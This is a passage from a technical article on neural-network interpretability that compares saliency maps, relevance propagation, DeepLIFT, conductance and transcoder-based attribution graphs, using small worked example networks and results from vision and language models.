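On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method should depend on the network it explains, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their few examples, which they judge mostly by eye, are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it is as good as the plain gradient.

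Researchers still use the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to ImageNet photographs and cites a 2023 finding that maps can stay deceptively similar because some of the input's structure survives the randomization. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

For someone looking for circuits there is a more basic limitation, because random weights also change the network's function. Network A shows the difference. Suppose we replace its output weights, 1 and 1, with −0.5 and 2, and compare this with replacing the whole network by Network B:

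| Change to Network A | Hidden units | Output at (3, 1) | Gradient at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two comparisons | 2 | (1, −1) |
| New output weights | The same two comparisons | −1 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Replacement by Network B | One comparison and two copies of inputs | 2 | (1, −1) |

Passing the randomization test therefore shows that a map is sensitive to the function, but not that it is sensitive to the circuit. Randomizing one layer at a time has the same problem, because each change normally alters the function too. So does training on shuffled labels, because the networks that learned them could only guess on new images, while the normally trained ones classified them well.

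A corresponding test for circuits would change the internal steps, keep the function the same, and require the map to change. Plain gradients would always fail this test. Barez and colleagues take a compatible view in their survey, recommending input attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing but considering it insufficient on its own to explain the internal computation.

### Vision networks whose circuits are known to differ

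A more direct experiment would compare the gradient maps of trained vision networks whose circuits had been shown by other means to differ. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published one. Two networks that compute exactly the same function would have identical gradient maps, but comparing networks from separate training runs would show how often different circuits come with visibly different maps.

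In the closest work, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on the same data, varying the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or the random removal of units during training. Without knowing the networks' circuits, they compared the maps of pairs that gave an image the same label, using plain gradients and three other methods. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the most important features, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. They explicitly decline to draw conclusions about internal mechanisms from these maps.

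Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used several pretrained vision networks to predict people's judgments of how authentic an image was. The maps produced by Grad-CAM and by two methods that alter parts of the image were typically stable across training runs of one architecture but agreed only weakly between architectures, even when the predictions were about equally good. Different architectures must compute differently in some respects, but the study did not identify those differences, so it cannot show whether the maps reflected them.

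*FlyHack* (2026) compares ordinary convolutional networks with models of a fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real one. The two kinds of network also differ in their training schedules, their use of feedback and much else, so the paper does not attribute any difference between them to the wiring. Shared wiring did not guarantee a shared circuit among the fly models. A search for a set of cell types that could preserve a chosen response succeeded in 25 of the 50 models.

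The opposite inference, that networks with similar saliency maps work in similar ways, is just as hard to support. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a digit classifier kept almost the same saliency map after losing 95% of its weights, and treats such maps as showing the model's internal strategy. The pruned network may well use what remains of the original circuit, but matching maps cannot establish that. Benchmarks do not yet help, because those mentioned in *HiLRP* (2026), such as FunnyBirds, test attributions on artificial images whose known answers are about the image rather than the network's circuit.

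Suitable networks already exist outside vision. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The team then searched each network for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that replacing their values with those from another sequence switched the output to match that sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Language models that differed only in their random seed needed two or three attention heads to complete a sentence with the right name, at a stricter threshold of 95%. These groups were found by replacing values inside the networks, so they could serve as an independent standard for checking gradient maps.

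## Layer-wise attribution

Like the searches that found those small groups of hidden units, attribution methods can work inside a network. A method can change the calculation that backpropagation does at each layer, or keep the hidden units' scores instead of reporting only the final map. The argument about saliency maps applies only if a map depends solely on the function's gradient, which need not be true of these methods.

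### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as an amount to share out among the inputs. It starts with a relevance equal to the output, divides this among the units in the layer below, and repeats until it reaches the input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the method as a local redistribution rule for each neuron. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to it:

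R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j, with z_ij = a_i · w_ij

Here a_i is the value of unit i and w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

At (3, 1), Network A's first hidden unit contributes the whole output, so it gets a relevance of 2. Its value is 3 − 1 = 2, so x1 receives 3/2 of the relevance and x2 receives −1/2 of it, which gives an attribution of (3, −1). In Network B, the hidden units get relevances of 4, −3 and 1. The first passes 6 to x1 and −2 to x2, the second passes −3 to x1, and the third passes 1 to x2. The totals are again (3, −1).

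Without biases, the basic rule gives the same input map as gradient times input. Suppose every active unit j in a layer has relevance a_j·g_j, where g_j is the derivative of the output with respect to that unit. The rule's denominator, Σ_k z_kj, equals a_j and cancels, which leaves R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·g_j = a_i·g_i. The relevance therefore has the same form one layer down, and at the input it is gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports this equivalence for networks with piecewise linear activations. Although the basic rule passes relevance through every layer, its final map cannot distinguish two circuits that a gradient cannot distinguish.

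These maps tend to be noisy on photographs. A popular alternative, the positive-contributions rule, ignores every negative contribution:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ ) · R_j, with z_ij⁺ = max(z_ij, 0)

In Network A, only x1 contributes positively to the active unit, so the map is (2, 0). In Network B, the first and third hidden units contribute 4 and 1 to the output, so the first gets 4/5 of the output, or 1.6, and the third gets 0.4. The second unit gets nothing because its weight to the output is negative. The first unit's 1.6 all goes to x1 and the third unit's 0.4 goes to x2, so the map is (1.6, 0.4).

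*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the positive rule by treating a unit's relevance as a function of the layer below. It makes a linear approximation of that function around a point where the relevance is zero, uses this to find each lower unit's share, and repeats the step for the next layer. Other choices of point lead to other rules, such as the gamma rule in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance among the lower units. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive rule. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using different rules in different layers works better in practice than using any single rule throughout.

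### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed DeepLIFT, which explains how far the output has moved from its value at a reference input. For a ReLU with input z and output y, it replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences from the reference, called a multiplier:

m = Δy / Δz

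For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. They combine across layers in the same way as derivatives:

m(x_i → output) = Σ_j m(x_i → y_j) · m(y_j → output)

The score of x_i is its multiplier times Δx_i, and the scores add up to the change in the output. This version is called the Rescale rule. With (0, 0) as the reference in Networks A and B, the ratio is 1 for every active ReLU and 0 for every inactive one. These ratios equal the ReLUs' ordinary derivatives, so both networks get (3, −1).

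A second version, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative parts of the change in a unit's input and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. For Network A's first unit, the parts are 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. Adding the 3 raises the unit's value by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5. The −1 has an average effect of −0.5. The second unit adds −0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the map is (2, 0). Network B gets the same map because every hidden unit in both networks has at most one positive and one negative input. In that case, RevealCancel gives the SHAP scores, which depend only on the function the network computes.

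The agreement can fail when a network has biases. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of functionally equivalent networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, because the quantities inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, where both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the Rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. The upper network's bias is in the output unit, so it halves the scores of both inputs. The lower network's bias is in the unit that reads x1, so it reduces only x1's score. The basic relevance rule gives the same scores as the Rescale rule if its denominators leave out the biases. If they include the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both networks.

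Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU from above:

g_i = Σ_j w_ij · s_j · max(g_j, 0)

where s_j is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. In Network A, the one active unit receives a signal of 1, and the map is (1, −1). In Network B, the three units receive 2, −1 and 1. Discarding the −1 leaves 2 for x1 and −2 + 1 = −1 for x2. The method can also miss an input altogether. In the upper network of the pair with biases, x2 always scores zero, even where raising x2 lowers the output.

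| Method at (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic relevance rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | (2.4, −0.4) | (1.89, 0.11) |
| Positive-contributions rule | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

### Why a different map is not a circuit diagram

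One positive-rule map is enough to tell whether a network is A or B if those are the only candidates. Many other networks have the same map, so the map alone does not identify the circuit.

Suppose we add a cancelling pair of units to Network A. Both compute ReLU(x1 + x2), with outgoing weights of 2 and −2. At (3, 1) they add 8 and −8 to the output, which stays at 2. The positive rule counts the 8 but not the −8, so the unit with weight 2 receives 8/10 of the output, or 1.6. It passes 1.2 to x1 and 0.4 to x2. The comparing unit receives the remaining 0.4, which all goes to x1. The map is now (1.6, 0.4), the same as Network B's.

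The network still subtracts in both directions, but its map has changed and now matches the map of a network that works differently. An input map has only one number per input, no matter how many units contribute to that number.

The same thing can happen in a large image classifier. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* applied VGG19 to grids of pictures and connected each class score to only one cell, so the other cells could not affect it. Adding another linear layer that left the function unchanged moved nearly all of the positive rule's relevance to the disconnected cells. A user would conclude that the classifier relied on pictures that had no influence on its answer.

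### Keeping the scores of hidden units

Relevance propagation calculates scores for the hidden units before it reaches the inputs. Under the basic rule, these scores were 2 and 0 in Network A, and 4, −3 and 1 in Network B. The scores distinguish the networks, although the final maps are identical.

True gradients can supply such scores too. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split integrated gradients into the parts that flow through each hidden unit. They define the conductance of unit y for input x_i as

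Cond_i^y(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂x_i) dα

with both derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′), a point on the line from the baseline to the input. The unit's total conductance is the sum over all inputs. With a zero baseline, the scores at (3, 1) are:

| Hidden unit | Through x1 | Through x2 | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: ReLU(x1 − x2) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Network A: ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
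| Network B: ReLU(x1 − x2) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Network B: ReLU(x1) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Network B: ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have integrated gradients of (3, −1), which are the sums of their "through x1" and "through x2" columns. The networks differ only in the individual entries, which an input map adds together.

The totals also predict the effect of deleting a unit. Without its first hidden unit, Network B would output −2 instead of 2, a drop of 4. In deeper networks the match is only approximate. Dhamdhere and colleagues deleted important filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern at every position in the image) from an Inception image classifier, one at a time, for 100 images. The correlation between a filter's score and the resulting drop in the class score was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.07 for activation alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues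 consider the test biased towards gradient times activation because deleting one unit resembles taking a gradient.

"How Important Is a Neuron?" favours conductance because, like integrated gradients, it still credits a unit after the output has levelled off, where gradient times activation gives zero. In an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers examined, deleting an average of 3.7 of those with the highest conductance was enough to change the classifier's answer. Some filters scored highly for pictures of different objects, including one that highlighted glare and another that highlighted red regions.

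Biases provide a different kind of unit score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network is exactly

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j

where b_j is the bias of unit j. Each term in the second sum is a unit's score. All these scores are zero in Networks A and B, which have no biases. But they do separate Sundararajan and colleagues' pair of networks at (3, 1). Both have an input part of (3, −1) and a bias score of −1, which belongs to the output unit in the upper network and to the unit that reads x1 in the lower one.

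Scores for hidden units reflect internal structure, and someone who could only run the network could not calculate them. They measure how much of the output passes through a unit, but working out what the unit computes takes further evidence, such as its weights. Scores at a single input may also miss part of the circuit. For example, Network A's second unit scores zero at (3, 1), as a useless unit would, and its role appears only at inputs such as (1, 3).

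*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that total conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its values follow as the input moves away from the baseline. A layer's scores therefore depend on that path and on the function from the layer to the output. If two networks have the same hidden values in one layer but different circuits above it that compute the same function, they have equal conductance in that layer, so distinguishing them also requires scores from later layers.

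### Rules that largely ignore later layers

An attribution rule that uses a network's internal layers may still miss much of what they compute. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many modified backpropagation rules produce almost the same attribution map regardless of what the later layers compute.

"When Explanations Lie" (Sixt et al., 2020) proves why relevance maps from the positive rule depend so little on the upper layers. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices brings every starting vector close to a multiple of one fixed vector. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it is split 0.52 to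 0.48 after five layers. If it starts on the second, the split is 0.48 to 0.52. The two maps are almost equal, even though the relevance started on different units.

Sixt and colleagues tested image classifiers by replacing the relevance in a late layer with random numbers and propagating it down to the early layers. Under nearly every modified rule, different random vectors came to point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were the basic relevance rule and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it failed too.

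The failure also appears without any randomization. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive rule produced nearly identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" outputs. The choice between these labels depends on the last layer, so a method that cannot show the difference misses the part of the circuit that determines the label.

Convolutional layers connect only nearby positions, so the relevance settles into a fixed pattern separately in each part of the picture. Later layers barely affect which details stand out within a region, but they can still make one region brighter than another. This can explain why one extra layer near the output moved almost all of the relevance in the VGG19 experiment.

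Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation that also covers guided backpropagation. A unit without a bias is active only if its incoming weights point roughly in the direction of the input. Adding up the weights of many active units, with negative signals filtered out, therefore gives something that resembles the input. They proved that the map is approximately a copy of the input in a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights. This helps explain why such maps look clear and why randomizing the weights barely changes them.

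Developers of relevance propagation replied to the randomization tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They point out that if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, the upper layers cannot make it matter, so a good map should leave it blank before and after randomization. They also prove that pure noise scores very well on the usual measure of how much a map has changed, so this measure favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. When they blurred parts of the image to see which regions affected the classifier's output, guided backpropagation and several relevance rules identified those regions better than plain or integrated gradients.

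This is a good reason not to rank methods by randomization alone. It also explains why maps for two classes should overlap somewhat, since both depend on the same lower layers, but it hardly explains why maps for a cat and a dog should be almost identical. Binder and colleagues illustrate their argument with relevance maps produced by a mixture of rules, and the case for that mixture does not carry over to using the positive rule throughout the network.

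### Whether dependence on the implementation is a fault

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and relevance propagation because these methods can give different maps for equivalent networks. They trace the problem to finite differences, which do not generally combine across layers the way derivatives do. Janizek and colleagues share the objection. The cancelling pair in Network A supports it, at least for maps of the inputs, because two units that cancel each other should not change an account of how the output depends on x1 and x2.

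The defenders mostly argue that their rules explain outputs better. Binder and colleagues cite the blurring experiment. Shrikumar and colleagues cite the function min(x1, x2), for which gradients and integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while RevealCancel divides it equally. But a method can divide the credit equally without depending on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the averaging used in SHAP also does so, and they consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

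One defence that bears directly on circuits is that a network's internal steps are worth explaining in their own right. Dhamdhere and colleagues come close to this when they say they rely on the network's own abstractions, meaning its filters. Two of the three people who proposed the invariance axiom helped to write that paper a year later. Conductance is consistent with the axiom because its totals for the inputs are integrated gradients, which are the same for all equivalent networks. Its scores for hidden units have to depend on the circuit, since equivalent networks can have different numbers of units.

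On this view, an input map should not depend on the implementation, but a description of the circuit must. The positive rule and guided backpropagation produce input maps that mix information about the function and its implementation, so a reader cannot tell which one a bright pixel reflects. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, saying that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic methods when researchers apply it to internal representations, although concerns about its reliability remain.

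### Use in transformers

Most large vision and language models are now transformers, and relevance propagation needs an extra rule for the products in their attention layers. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values they multiply.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which is 24, the scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies x1 by x2, and 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies x2 by x3. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases. The scores carry information about the circuit, since the input multiplied last gets the largest share, but only someone who already knew that the network multiplied three numbers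 could read them that way.

They also compared both methods with the effect of leaving out one input at a time from BERT, a language model, on two sets of reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with this standard, mainly because ignoring the attention weights helped in the middle and late layers. Leaving out an input tests only the model's input-output function, so this result shows that CP-LRP better identifies which inputs matter, but it may still be a worse account of how attention works.

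Researchers have also scored learned features inside vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a standard classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. The autoencoders learned features from each model's residual stream, the running set of values to which each layer adds its results. Human annotators labelled 6,600 of these features. Features in early layers represented things like colours and corners, while some in later layers responded to whole objects or to parts such as animals' foreheads.

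To find a circuit for one image, the method starts at the last layer and selects the features that contribute most to the class score. It then works backwards, selecting the features that contribute most to those already chosen. A feature's contribution is its distance from its median value times the gradient of the class score, taken through the chosen later features. This resembles gradient times input, except that the inputs are features inside the network.

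Plain gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the method corrects them with LibraGrad, which removes some backward paths and rescales others. The table shows how much of the class score the selected features could account for on 1,500 photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Random features | Chosen with plain gradients | Chosen with corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
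| Standard classifier | 30.2% | 74.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 64.1% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 52.2% | 82.3% |

The corrected quantity is no longer the true gradient of the model's function, so it is not guaranteed to be implementation invariant, but it selected better features. The scores here have to predict the effect of removing parts of the network, so it is reasonable for them to depend on the implementation.

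*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* acknowledges that a circuit can account for the output without following the model's own steps, so it also measured how active later features in a circuit were when earlier ones were missing. Their activity fell by a little over half on average, so the selected features influence one another, but much of their activity has other sources. The method also averages each feature over all the patches of an image and bypasses the attention layers, which keeps the circuits small enough to read but hides how information moves between parts of the image.

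## Attribution graphs and what they add

A circuit includes the connections between units, but a hidden unit's score does not identify the earlier units that activated it or the later units it affects. An attribution graph scores both the units and their connections, so it is a fuller answer to the argument about saliency maps than unit scores are. Researchers developed these graphs for language models and have since built them for models that read or produce images.

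### The graphs of Networks A and B

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input values, the active hidden units or learned features, and the output. Each edge from a source s to a target t has the score

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the value of the source and w(s→t) is the effective weight. The effective weight is the change in the total arriving at t, before any ReLU, for each unit of change in s. In Networks A and B the effective weights are simply the ordinary weights. With their real hidden units as nodes, the graphs at the input (3, 1) are:

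```
Network A

x1 ──  3 ──┐
           ├──> ReLU(x1 − x2) = 2 ──  2 ──> output = 2
x2 ── −1 ──┘

Network B

x1 ──  3 ──┐
           ├──> ReLU(x1 − x2) = 2 ──  4 ──┐
x2 ── −1 ──┘                              │

├──> output = 2
x1 ──  3 ─────> ReLU(x1) = 3 ─────── −3 ──┤

│
x2 ──  1 ─────> ReLU(x2) = 1 ───────  1 ──┘
```

The values on the edges into a node add up to the node's total, so the comparing unit gets 3 − 1 = 2 in both networks. Network A's second unit is off at this input, so it does not appear in the graph.

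An effective weight, like an input gradient, is a derivative, but it connects two neighbouring nodes instead of the network's input and output. A path's contribution to the output is its first edge multiplied by the effective weights further along. In Network B, x1 contributes 3 · 2 = 6 through the comparing unit and 3 · (−1) = −3 through its own unit. Gradient times input gives only the sum of these contributions, but the graph, like conductance, shows them separately. It can do this because it uses weights and hidden values, so the first premise of the argument about saliency maps is false for it.

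The two networks' graphs also remain different after padding. Suppose we again add two cancelling units to Network A, both computing ReLU(x1 + x2), with outgoing weights of 2 and −2. Under the positive-contributions rule, these units made Network A's map identical to Network B's. In the graph, they appear as two extra nodes with edges of 8 and −8 to the output, and the original comparing unit's edges are unchanged.

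### Transcoders and the replacement model

The hidden units of a large network are often too hard to interpret to serve as nodes in an attribution graph. In a transformer, many of these units are in the MLP layers, small networks that process each position separately between attention steps. Sparse autoencoders can find more interpretable features before and after an MLP layer. But an earlier feature affects a later one through many nonlinear units, so the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one changes from input to input.

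To avoid this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder is a wider network with one hidden layer, trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input while using few features at a time:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z(x) + b_dec

training loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ_i z_i(x)

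The loss penalises prediction errors and, with weight λ, the total activity of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to the feature's activity.

When an earlier feature s acts directly on a later feature t at the same position, the edge has a simple form:

A(s→t) = z_s · (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

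Only z_s depends on the input. The dot product in the bracket is fixed after training, so one can study it without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each entry in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary would directly activate one feature in the first layer. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames. They also tried to interpret 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features from a larger model without knowing which were which. The two kinds were about equally interpretable, with a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse-autoencoder features.

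Swapping every MLP layer for transcoders gives a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the same feature doesn't have to be repeated in layer after layer of the graph. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is not good enough to explain a particular output.

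### Building the graph for one input

Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model to match the original exactly on the input they want to explain. The whole procedure is:

1. Run the original network on the input and record its internal values.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other, and the denominators that the network uses to normalize its values. Both keep their recorded values from then on.
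3. At each MLP layer, add the difference between its real output and the transcoder's prediction, MLP(x) − TC(x), as a fixed error term.
4. Calculate the edges. The only nonlinear steps left are those inside the features, so the total arriving at each feature is a plain sum of contributions.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Change some of the features in the original network and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

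With the frozen steps included, the effective weight between two features is

w(s→t) = (decoder vector of s)ᵀ · J · (encoder vector of t)

where J is the matrix of derivatives from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. With cross-layer transcoders, one adds up such a term for every layer to which s writes. An edge can thus still be a sum over several routes, because two features may be linked through many attention heads (the separate mixing units of an attention step). The graph separates paths that run through different features, but not routes that pass through none.

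The error terms keep the arithmetic exact. If an MLP layer outputs 2.0 and its transcoder predicts 1.9, an error node carries the remaining 0.1. The error node has edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, because nobody knows what produced that remainder. Strong edges from error nodes suggest that the graph is missing part of the computation. How much is missing varies a lot. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper on an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report completeness of about 0.95 for graphs of two small language models, on a scale where 1 means that error nodes contribute nothing. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found that in graphs of an image generator, features accounted for only 46% of the total arriving at a typical image feature. Error nodes carried 30%, some of it from features that the search had not followed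 further.

Freezing also has a drawback. Because it treats the attention pattern as given, much as CP-LRP does, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In one example, the language model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG)". The graph had paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features for giving that word's first letter. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended, which the graph leaves out. For the same reason, the paths in such a graph need not add up to the original network's input gradient, unlike those in Networks A and B.

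Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people usually group similar features by hand before describing the circuit.

The last step is necessary because the replacement model can reach the right output through steps that the original model does not take, which is a failure of mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of changing features generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

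### How written words reach a classifier's answer

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can misclassify a picture that has a word written on it. If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, the model may label it an orange. A saliency map could highlight the letters, showing that they matter, but not whether the letters and the dog affect the answer through the same connections. Someone would need to know that to block the letters' effect without also blocking the dog's.

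Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for those connections without training transcoders. Their nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and they score edges by activation patching, which means replacing values from one run of the network with values from another. To find the circuit for zebras, for example, they run the network on a photograph of a zebra and on a copy in which software has painted over the animal. They then go through the edges one at a time and let each carry its value from the altered copy. If the score for "zebra" barely changes, they drop the edge. The input to a component v becomes

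input to v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

where r_u is what component u contributes, x and x̃ are the original and altered images, and i_uv is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the others.

In a standard vision transformer, patching needed fewer than 10% of the edges for near-perfect accuracy on the target class. Patching has to try every edge at least once, so two faster methods instead estimate the effect of each replacement from gradients. The better one averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients do, and needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The other did little better than removing edges at random. Taking gradients between internal points therefore avoids the argument about equivalent networks, but not the older problem that a gradient measures the effect of a small change, while patching makes a large one.

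The circuit found for a class varies with the photographs used in the search. When two searches for the same class used different samples of 128 photographs, the resulting circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of the edges that appeared in either one. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the network, where several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job.

For the written words, they used the picture with text as the original and the picture without it as the altered copy. They estimated how the text shifted the values leaving each component in the resulting circuit, and subtracted that shift while the model classified new pictures. The results for two kinds of added text were:

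| | Large text, before | Large text, after | Text along the border, before | Text along the border, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled with the written word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy on pictures with text | 34.7% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy on pictures without text | 57.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

They chose the strength of the correction to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the first row partly reflects that choice. It is more informative that accuracy fell only a little, at least for large text. When they applied the same correction to an equal number of edges outside the circuit, the attacks kept working until the model's general performance had badly deteriorated. This is good evidence that the text influences the model through the circuit, but it doesn't show what any component computes, because an attention head or an MLP layer can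 do many things at once.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used transcoder features as nodes, which gives a more detailed picture of the route. The paper studied icons for abstract words, some of which spelled the word. For those icons, many of the paths in CLIP ran from features for colours and strokes to features for text and then to the answer. Such paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. A saliency map might well mark the same letters in both models, even though their later features respond to different things.

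### Concepts between the picture and the answer

Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a vision model recognises something that has no appearance of its own, such as anger. An icon for "angry" might show a red face and flames. A saliency map can mark the flames, but it cannot show a concept that arises halfway through the network. In the attribution graphs, features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire became more influential in later layers, before the model reached the abstract word.

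Their transcoders were fairly accurate. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of CLIP with them lowered its accuracy on the icons from 74.3% to 72.9%. The names of the features are less certain. The researchers had a language model list what was visible in each icon, and named each feature after the items that tended to be present when it was active. For any particular icon, they kept only the names of items in that icon, so a feature can be called "fire" only when there is fire in the picture, even if it also responds to other things. Human judges looked at 300 strong links between a named feature and an abstract word. Where a majority agreed, they judged 74.6% of the links to have a specific connection in meaning, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong words.

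These graphs also leave out negative edges. The method gives the output a credit of 1, then divides each node's credit among the sources with positive edges to it, in proportion to those edges. This is the same arithmetic as the positive-contributions rule. In Network B at (3, 1), it would discard the edge of −3 and give x1 and x2 credits of 0.8 and 0.2, which are the rule's scores of 1.6 and 0.4 divided by the output. A cancelling pair of units could therefore receive most of the credit here too.

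To test the graphs, they added random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. At the second-highest of four noise levels, disturbing the features that held half of the credit cut the probability of the correct word to about a seventh of its original value. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. This comparison favors the circuit, because about 95% of features are inactive for any given image and they did not match the outside features for activity.

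In a second test, the researchers kept the circuit and removed everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of features of the same size. Its score reached 98% of the original only after they restored the most active 4% of the other features, which must be most of the features that were active at all. Restoring all the other features did not help when they replaced the circuit with random features, so the circuit was necessary for the answer but far from sufficient.

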